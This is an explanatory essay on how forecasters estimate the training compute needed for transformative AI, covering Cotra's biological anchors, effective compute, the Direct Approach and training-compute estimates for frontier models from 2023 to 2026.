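# What AI capabilities from 2023 to 2026 imply about the compute needed for transformative AI

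## What does it mean to say how much compute transformative AI needs?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate when it might arrive, some forecasters have started by asking how much computation, or "compute", a developer would have to use to train it. Compute is easier to measure than data or algorithms, which, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out, lack standard units. Also, many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive.

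*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the most influential attempt to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, used the human brain as its main guide. Ajeya Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Estimates from before 2024 ranged from about 1e24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to beyond 1e40, and the influential medians were near 1e35 or 1e36. Companies have since trained models with roughly 1e25 to 1e27 operations, and those models reason, write software and work as agents. Whether this should change anyone's mind about the earlier estimates depends on what those estimates meant, which is easy to misunderstand.

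### Counting computation

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, instead measures a chip's speed. Because the totals are so large, forecasters talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Going from 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP is an increase of two OOMs, or a factor of 100.

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, and an algorithm then adjusts all the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Each prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the adjustments takes about twice as many operations, so a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters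 and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3e23 FLOP. A developer can use more compute by enlarging the model, training it on more text, or both. Training compute also includes any reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. A single answer takes little, but the total grows with every answer, and a model that writes out long reasoning before it replies uses much more. OpenAI uses some of its chips for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The estimates discussed here are for training compute.

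More training compute makes it possible to train a larger network, which can represent more patterns, on more data, which gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers have found that prediction error falls quite smoothly as both grow, and test scores have mostly improved as it falls. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for every tenfold increase in compute beyond 1e24 FLOP. On the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, the gain is about 17 points, with much more noise.

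In the same data, newer models beat older ones that used equal compute, so capability must depend on more than raw FLOP. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements.

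### Effective compute and the base year

Forecasters account for this with a quantity called effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A better training method shifts the curve to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute. If it takes a third as much, the efficiency gain is three, and each FLOP used with the new method counts as three used with the old one.

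A compute requirement is only meaningful if we know which year's algorithms it assumes. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would take 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that efficiency triples every year. By 2025, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 243, so the same AI would take about 4e27 physical FLOP. Someone who compared the 2020 figure with a 2025 training run of 5e26 FLOP would conclude that the run fell short by a factor of 2,000, when the real shortfall would be a factor of about eight.

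The answer also depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. The best guess in the same Epoch AI article is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead, the 1e30 requirement would have shrunk to 1e25 by 2025, and the run would have used fifty times that much compute.

Cotra's distribution uses 2020 as its base year, and she stresses that later base years would put more probability on low levels of compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) also uses 2020, and extends Cotra's framework to the question of how fast AI would go from automating some work to automating all of it. Davidson defines the requirement as the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 would have succeeded if they had been given it and two to five years to experiment and design a training run. Nobody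 could have run this experiment, and the definition assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough.

The conversion between base years is also rough. It assumes that each improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, which isn't true of at least some improvements. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the architecture of current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. A requirement of 1e35 FLOP in 2020 terms therefore refers to a scale at which nobody has measured 2020 algorithms. Much of the measured gain may also come from better data, chosen to suit the tasks that developers want models to do well on, and that gain may not carry over in full to whatever transformative AI has to do.

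### From a requirement to a date

Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a thousand, so forecasters state it as a probability distribution over the logarithm of FLOP. They use the logarithm because plausible values differ by orders of magnitude. Both 1e30 and 1e36 are plausible, and on a linear axis ending at 1e36, everything below 1e35 would be squeezed into the first tenth. A median of 1e35 means a 50% chance that 1e35 FLOP or less would be enough, and a distribution with that median can still put substantial probability on 1e30. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. She also assigned about 10% probability to the requirement exceeding the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

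To forecast a date, a forecaster also needs to estimate the effective compute that developers will have in each future year. This compute depends on how much they will spend on a training run, how many FLOP they can buy per dollar, and how efficient algorithms are by then. For example, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2040 is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the effective compute available in 2040.

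The second ingredient, the growth rate of effective compute, can be wrong even when the requirement is right, and that seems to be most of what went wrong with Cotra's forecast, whose median fell in the early 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the part of the model Cotra says she spent the least time on. If the requirement is 1e35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above the roughly 1e23 used to train GPT-3, reaching it takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. The arrival date moves from about 2042 to about 2032 with no change in the requirement. Astral Codex Ten reports that rerunning Davidson's full model with the observed growth rates gives about 2030.

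Davidson used Cotra's requirement distribution unchanged, added larger budgets and the speed-up from AI helping with AI research, and got a median of 2043 instead of the earlier model's 2053. So a change in a forecaster's dates is, by itself, weak evidence about their view of the requirement. A forecast could also get the date right while greatly overestimating both the requirement and the rate of growth.

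The dates also look more certain than they should, because the final range of years leaves out the uncertainty in the forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms. The *comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* criticizes the use of a single best guess for each forecast.

### Which AI counts as transformative?

Cotra defined a "transformative model" as one that would have an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution once many copies were running. Her definition doesn't specify what the model must be able to do, and forecasters disagree about that.

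Davidson's threshold is AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Cognitive tasks" include every part of a job that someone could do remotely, as well as the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe. He also distinguishes AI that can *perform* these tasks from AI that can *automate* them, which requires enough inference compute to run a copy in place of every worker.

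Automating remote work is a somewhat lower bar, since it excludes physical jobs such as plumbing. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do nearly everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought much less would suffice. If AI automated most machine learning research and engineering, it could speed up AI progress many times over, and better AI systems would then automate the rest. At ten times the usual pace, a decade of work on an AI scientist would take a year.

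That lower bar assumes that the automated researchers deliver the speed-up, and they may not if progress is limited mainly by the computing power needed for experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, addresses this by forecasting a series of milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, able to replace an AI company's whole coding staff. A later one is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some of the group's simulations, getting from the earlier milestones to the later ones takes months, while in others progress stalls until more compute is available.

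A less demanding definition of transformative AI lowers the compute requirement, even when the evidence and the assumptions about how AI works stay the same. Any training run that produces AI capable of all cognitive tasks also produces AI capable of the tasks in AI research, so the minimum training compute for AI research can't exceed the minimum for all cognitive tasks. The difference could be large: Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform a fifth of them, and he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. Definitions also change survey forecasts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI academics polled in 2023 gave a median of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another. When two forecasters give different compute requirements, it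 therefore helps to check first whether they mean the same AI.

### What the recent models could show

In *Model counts*, the research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its records with an estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP, according to figures Epoch AI published in 2026. Do models of this size give a reason to lower the old distributions, raise them, or leave them unchanged?

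The absence of transformative AI so far is one kind of evidence about how much compute it needs. Each training run that fails to produce it makes it less likely that so little compute is enough. Cotra adjusted for this in 2020. The game-playing system AlphaStar had used about 1e23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute, or even a few orders of magnitude more, could yield transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, or at least built something hugely profitable. She therefore gave no weight to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, left those above 1e27 unchanged, and phased out the penalty in between, so that 1e25 kept half its weight. Of her six hypotheses, the one with the lowest compute requirement, that training needs about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, lost about 30% of its probability. The next lowest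 lost about 10%, and the other four lost less than 5% each.

Davidson's definition weakens this evidence. It allows experts a few years to learn how to use a given amount of compute, and the companies that trained the first models at 5e26 FLOP hadn't had that time. A disappointing run may only mean that its designers hadn't yet learned how to use that much compute well.

The other kind of evidence is what the models can do. According to Astral Codex Ten, which cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, by 2026 models could handle most tasks that take a person seconds, were working through those that take hours, and were close to handling those that take a full day. If abilities rise fairly steadily with effective compute, one can estimate how much more compute transformative AI needs by extending the trend, without comparing models to the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff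 Model* takes this approach and treats benchmark trends as better evidence about the requirement than any comparison with biology. The weakness is that someone has to decide what level of measured ability corresponds to transformative AI, and no transformative model exists to check that decision against.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in how far they can move a forecast. At the illustrative rate of tripling per year, 5e26 FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The absence of transformative AI at that level is evidence against a forecast of 1e28, but it barely changes a distribution with most of its weight between 1e33 and 1e37. Shifting that distribution by several orders of magnitude would have to come from evidence about the models' abilities.

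## How were the estimates based on brains and scaling laws built?

The human brain is the only known system that can do what transformative AI would have to do, but there is no direct way to derive a training requirement from it. One could count the computation a brain performs while growing up, or all the computation nervous systems performed while evolution was producing brains. Or one could take only the brain's speed and estimate the compute needed to train a neural network that runs about as fast. The estimates range from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP. Cotra turned these ideas into six hypotheses, gave each a probability distribution, and combined them, weighted by how plausible she found each one. When she released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that most of her effort had gone into the framework.

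### From a brain to a model

Four of the six hypotheses start from the brain's computing speed. According to a report by Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith, a brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. Counting one operation per signal gives 1e13 to 2e15 FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s.

Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 1e16, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy. The 1e16 is per "subjective second", the time in which the model does as much thinking as a person does in one second. On fast chips, a subjective second could be much shorter than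 a real one.

Cotra then used the model's computing speed to make a rough estimate of its number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Human talking speed, reading speed and reaction times suggest that the model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Cotra chose about 30, which gives the model 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and nearly 2,000 times as many as GPT-3.

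### Data and horizon length

The cost of training that model depends on how much experience it needs. Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of data points the model has to learn from. Measurements on existing networks suggested an α of about 0.8, which means doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%. One of her worked examples sets K to 1,700. At that value, a model with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

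H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act or think before anyone can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. H is about one subjective second for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be years for running a company. The model has to run for H seconds to produce each data point, so training with a tenfold longer horizon takes ten times as much compute.

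In Cotra's medium-horizon case, H is about 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds. Multiplying 1e16 by 32,000 and by 6.5e14 gives 2e35 FLOP. Her published median is 3e34, about seven times lower, which is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. She multiplied whole probability distributions rather than their central values, which can give a different result when some of the distributions are skewed.

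The largest of those is the horizon, H. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and split the range into three anchors. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from there to nearly two weeks, and long ones up to 32 years. Their median requirements are 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP. All three assume the same model and the same number of data points, so the seven orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest medians come entirely from the horizon.

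Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, since a scientist's work keeps leading to problems that no training set contains. GPT-3, by contrast, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar played 400,000 years' worth of StarCraft, a game that people master in a few years. Researchers had used the same basic training algorithm for decades without greatly reducing how much data it needed. She therefore expected that they would have to use meta-learning, which trains the ability to learn and in which each data point is a whole episode of mastering something unfamiliar. Evolution selected for this ability over animal generations lasting months or years, and she used that length of time as the naive guess for H.

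Developers might find ways around this. A human supervisor can reward behavior that is likely to help later, as adults do with children's homework, so the model gets feedback immediately. A long-term decision can result from a chain of short reasoning steps, each of which a model could learn separately. Some long tasks may mostly need short-term skills. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played games of about 20 minutes but trained with a horizon of about two minutes, and its excellent tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

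In a toy model from Cotra's report, training devotes a fraction q of its data to behavior lasting one second, the same fraction of the remainder to behavior lasting ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. If q is 0.8, because skills learned on short tasks mostly carry over to longer ones, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it's 4.4 years. Two researchers who disagree only about how well skills transfer could therefore differ by five orders of magnitude in the compute they think necessary.

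Later experiments gave the formula some support. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) reports that compute requirements in reinforcement learning also grow as a power of model size, with a similar exponent, and that the multiplier varies a lot between environments. So horizon length seems to be a real quantity that can matter as much as Cotra supposed, though the experiments couldn't determine its value for transformative AI.

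### One lifetime, one genome, all of evolution

The lifetime anchor estimates total compute directly, without separate estimates of model size and data. A person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, that comes to 1e24 FLOP.

Assuming that the lifetime is the right thing to look at, Cotra centred her distribution for the requirement a thousand times higher than this, at 1e27. The median rose to 1e28 once she had discounted amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She called the factor of a thousand somewhat arbitrary, but she had three reasons for a large one. First, GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar on 10,000, without becoming transformative. Second, babies may be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces, language and physics, which a model would have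 to acquire in training. Third, Christiano's comparison had found that human-made things typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as natural ones, a wider gap than for running them, and training a model is more like manufacturing. Her distribution is also broad, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and a long tail toward higher values.

1e27 FLOP would run a model at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for 1e11 seconds, which is about the amount of experience that GPT-3 got from its training text. The lifetime anchor therefore implies that a model nearly 2,000 times larger than GPT-3 could be trained on the same amount of experience, whereas the scaling law implies that it would need thousands of times more. Cotra thought the anchor could still be right if researchers found a much more data-efficient way to train a brain-sized model, or if a far smaller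 model, running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, were enough and could learn from data points lasting only one to ten seconds. She thought both unlikely, and her argument that some company would already have succeeded counted most heavily against this anchor. If the anchor were right, a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would have had a good chance of raising the yearly value added by AI from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions.

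The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but replaces the 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over short genomes that build brains, rather than over all possible brains, and researchers might do something similar. Training fewer parameters takes less data, so the median falls to 3e33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact model, which would have to perform millions of operations per parameter, whereas current networks perform at most about a hundred. She preferred to treat the genome as a hint about how much of a normal network's training has to involve long horizons.

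She also tested the anchor against what researchers had managed to build. By her formula, training a model between a bee and a mouse in size until it could learn a new video game in about an hour would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise that nobody had paid for it. But a mouse's genome is as long as a human's, and if genome length set the data requirement, the training would cost only a couple of million dollars. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and hadn't succeeded, which counted against the anchor.

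For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system performing about 1e4 FLOP/s, and that about 1e21 such creatures were alive at any time. Together they performed 1e25 FLOP/s. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 1e16 seconds, so the total is 1e41 FLOP. She could think of ways to use less computation than evolution did, such as smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, and gave the distribution a long tail toward lower values to reflect this. But she did not lower the median, partly because she might have underestimated evolution's computation in other ways.

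### The combined distribution

Cotra set the weights largely from the top down. She gave a 90% probability that the compute estimated by the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. AlphaStar had learned to play StarCraft using less computation in its whole training run than the ancestral nervous systems in her estimate performed in one second, so machine learning already seemed far more efficient than natural selection. She gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon anchor's estimate, or less, would be enough, because training algorithms had kept working as models grew and she saw no strong reason for them to stop. She then had to judge how to divide that 80% among the long-horizon anchor and the anchors that required less compute.

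| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Compute of one brain up to age 32, adjusted upward | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of about 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with 7.5e8 parameters, data points of years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of about 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
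| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of about a year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Compute of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| Not enough | More than any of the anchors predicts | none given | 10% |

The three hypotheses with the lowest compute requirements hold 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight adds another 15%, so the combined median falls close to the medium anchor's. It is a little higher, near 1e35, because the distributions overlap. For the last 10% of the weight, Cotra assumed in her forecast that nobody builds transformative AI this century, rather than estimating a requirement.

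These weights are her judgments, and she thought a reasonable person could depart from them. Such a person might give the last row 25%, or give the long-horizon anchor and all the anchors that need less compute a combined weight of a third instead of 80%. The second change alone would move the median up to the evolution anchor or higher.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra published shorter timelines, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 figure for 2036 had been 15%. She described which inputs she would change and in which direction, but didn't publish a new distribution over FLOP. Only some of those changes affect the compute requirement.

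The first one she listed was the lower bar of automating AI research instead of nearly all remote work, which reduced both the model size she had in mind and the horizon. Programming suits short horizons unusually well because there is a lot of code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. In biology, by comparison, much of the thinking behind an experiment never reaches the published paper.

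This weakened her argument for long horizons. If models that learn inefficiently can still speed up AI research, models that learn like people can come later. Cotra hadn't seen much evidence that human-like learning took less compute to train than she had thought. She said she would have been impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours. So she had mostly changed her mind about which abilities the first transformative models would need, and much less about how much compute it takes to train the abilities she had pictured in 2020.

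She also gave significant weight to "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. With the rest of the formula unchanged, the shorter horizon lowers the estimate from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP. She allowed for reinforcement learning after pretraining but expected it to need far less data.

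Other changes affected only the dates. Cotra had assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, but now thought the true figure was nearly ten times higher, which made a training run of any given size about ten times cheaper. She also expected early AI products to attract more investment and to help with research. Her probability rises by 3.75 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s because, she said, spending on training can't keep growing so fast for long.

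DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments seemed to raise the compute requirement. They found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to its 0.8 power as in Cotra's formula. The usual rule of thumb drawn from them is about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 3e14 parameters, that means 6e15 data points, about ten times what the formula gives. Cotra counted this as a reason for longer timelines.

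Several readers objected that DeepMind's discovery couldn't make AI harder to train, because it was a better way to spend a given amount of compute and anyone who preferred the old recipe could still use it. Needing more data per parameter does raise the compute requirement if a transformative model must be as large as a brain and fully trained for its size. But if the model only has to perform as well as a brain, a more efficient recipe lowers the requirement. One reader added that brains may be larger than is ideal, because an animal can't easily get more data without living longer. In that case, a smaller model trained on more data could match them. The objection seems right to me if the target is performance, but Cotra's method had fixed the model's size.

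### Estimating the requirement without a brain

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, fixed the performance instead. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, asked how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert couldn't tell from a person's. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from the Chinchilla scaling law for a model's prediction error:

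L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. A, B, α and β are fitted to experiments. E is constant and represents the unpredictability of the text itself, since even a perfect predictor can't always get the next word right.

Taken literally, the law implies that matching human text exactly would take infinite compute, because the error only approaches E. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), Barnett's account of the method, explains that a useful estimate therefore needs some small distance above E that counts as close enough. The method bases that distance on a hypothetical judge who reads a text and tries to work out whether a person or the model wrote it.

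On average, each token gives an ideal judge evidence equal to the model's excess error above E. Suppose the excess is 0.01 per token, measured in natural logarithms. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3 on the same scale, so the judge would typically reach them after 300 tokens. The model would pass for human over a paragraph but not over a few pages. Halving the excess error doubles the length over which it passes. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, and the method includes a factor for that.

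The forecaster then picks a length, such as that of a scientific paper, works out how low the excess error must be to fool a judge over that length, and uses the scaling law to find the compute. The result is very sensitive to these choices. If, for illustration, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess error, then fooling the judge over texts ten times as long takes about four million times the compute. Assuming a judge who needs a tenth as much text to reach a verdict has the same effect. Nobody has measured how perceptive an expert would be when reading the work of a nearly human model, so the forecaster has to assume a value, and that assumption can move the answer by several orders of magnitude.

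Barnett and Besiroglu describe the result as an upper bound. A model that could write whatever a scientist would write, over long stretches, could presumably do the scientist's thinking, but a model can also think well without writing like a person. A chess program, for example, can beat humans without reproducing their mistakes. A model trained to imitate text has to use some of its capacity to reproduce the quirks of the people who wrote it. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett says the calculation estimates how hard it could be to train a model that thinks reliably over long sequences. It isn't a prediction that anyone will train one by copying people.

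The bound depends on assumptions that may not hold. *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method, lists one of them: an AI is as competent as a person if nobody can distinguish its output from that person's. This is doubtful when the judge sees only the final text, because a paper can look like a scientist's work and still report experiments that never took place. The scaling law also has to hold far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it, and there has to be enough suitable text to train on.

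In his post, Barnett uses this kind of reasoning to reach a central range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with 1e40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. If efficiency triples every year, an illustrative rate, the central range becomes about 1e31 to 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which includes Cotra's median. The agreement is mildly reassuring because only one of the two methods relies on the brain, but it would be stronger evidence if the range were narrower.

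Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the bound with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithms to estimate the probability of transformative AI for each year. A commenter on Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* (2023) objected that a calculation built from upper-bound assumptions was being used as a forecast. Barnett replied that the calculation wasn't his overall view. His own distribution for the compute needed centred on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, and he thought it reasonable to reach such an estimate by adjusting the method's output downward.

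### Can biology say anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected Cotra's whole approach. He argued mainly that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no evidence of how much the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in the 1980s. He predicted when computers would match the brain's speed and expected human-level AI at about that time, but his forecast turned out to be far too early.

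A defender of Cotra can reply that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a mind and left out training, the part she worked hardest on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky took this objection seriously. He conceded that if one insists on a biological anchor for training, it should lie somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and childhood, in which a capable learner learns as much as it can from its experience. But he expected new methods to make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood, reducing the compute required in ways that no one could predict from trends in existing methods.

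Yudkowsky's objection conflicts with Cotra's numbers less than it seems to. Evolution and childhood are the two ends of her own range, and most of her probability lies between them. Her distribution also assumes 2020 algorithms, so a breakthrough in 2028 would count as faster algorithmic progress and wouldn't contradict it. The objection is stronger against her forecast of dates, which treats algorithmic progress as a smooth trend. It also weakens the case for relying on the median, because if the anchors only mark the ends of a range, biology gives no reason to expect the answer to be near the middle.

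In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the report. He still found it useful because he wanted limits on when transformative AI might arrive, not a best guess. Such limits can hold even if the estimates between them are badly wrong. If evolution's total computation would almost certainly be enough, and developers can expect to get a good part of the way there this century, then transformative AI this century is a serious possibility whatever the right horizon length is.

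It does need the upper limit to hold, though, and the evolution anchor may be too low for that. Cotra counted the computation inside animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Leaving out the environment hardly matters for language models, because storing text takes few resources compared with running the network. Rerunning evolution would require a simulated environment rich enough to reward intelligence, and Cotra acknowledged that this would take far more computation than the environments used in current training. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that this omission makes the anchor unsafe as an upper bound. Correcting it would matter a lot to someone who uses the report as Karnofsky does, but it would barely move Cotra's median, because the evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight and raising its requirement would leave nearly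 all of the probability below 1e35 unchanged.

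## How much compute have frontier models used since 2023, in the units of those estimates?

The medians of Cotra's six hypotheses range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Comparing a recent model with them requires the physical compute of its training run and the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. Outsiders can often estimate the physical compute to within a factor of two to five, but estimates of the algorithmic improvement differ by several orders of magnitude.

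### Training compute of named models

The most reliable estimates are calculated from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8e25 FLOP.

When a developer keeps those figures secret, compute can sometimes be estimated from the hardware instead. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 95 days. Each chip can perform at most 3.1e14 FLOP/s. If the chips averaged a third of that, which is typical for a large run, the total is about 2.1e25 FLOP.

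For models with neither kind of information, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the best-known models.

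| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Hardware and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and data |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
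| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 | Training cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars" |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Guess from its likely size relative to other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Chip-hours, scaled up from Grok-3 |

Some of these figures could be badly wrong. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for three months on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as some observers suspect, and the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed, the training used about 3e26 FLOP, nearly five times the figure in the table.

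The Grok 4 figure of 5e26 FLOP relies on Epoch AI's estimate that training took 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch AI based on what it calls vague public statements from xAI. At the chip's rated speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s, that much time allows at most 9e26 FLOP, so the chips would have had to average nearly 60% of their rated speed to reach 5e26. At 40%, the total would be 3.5e26, and Grok 4 might not be the largest known run. These speeds assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise 8-bit numbers, so two runs with the same FLOP count may not have done equivalent work.

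Several important models have no estimate. Epoch AI says only that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP. Their scores are a poor guide to their training compute because these models reason at length before answering, which raises the scores.

There is even less public information about the 2026 models. OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer reports that Nvidia made the GPUs. If they were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, running 100,000 of them for three months at 40% of their rated speed would come to about 8e26 FLOP, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training time or the total compute.

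Anthropic's models seem to have used much less. The company disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took under 1e26 FLOP each (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The opening post of the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this total includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. The statement covers some models that advanced the frontier, but since it says only "most", others may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute as a hobby, guesses in the same thread that Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3e26 FLOP. Other outsiders had guessed about 1e27 for Claude Mythos Preview, mainly from the number of chips Anthropic had.

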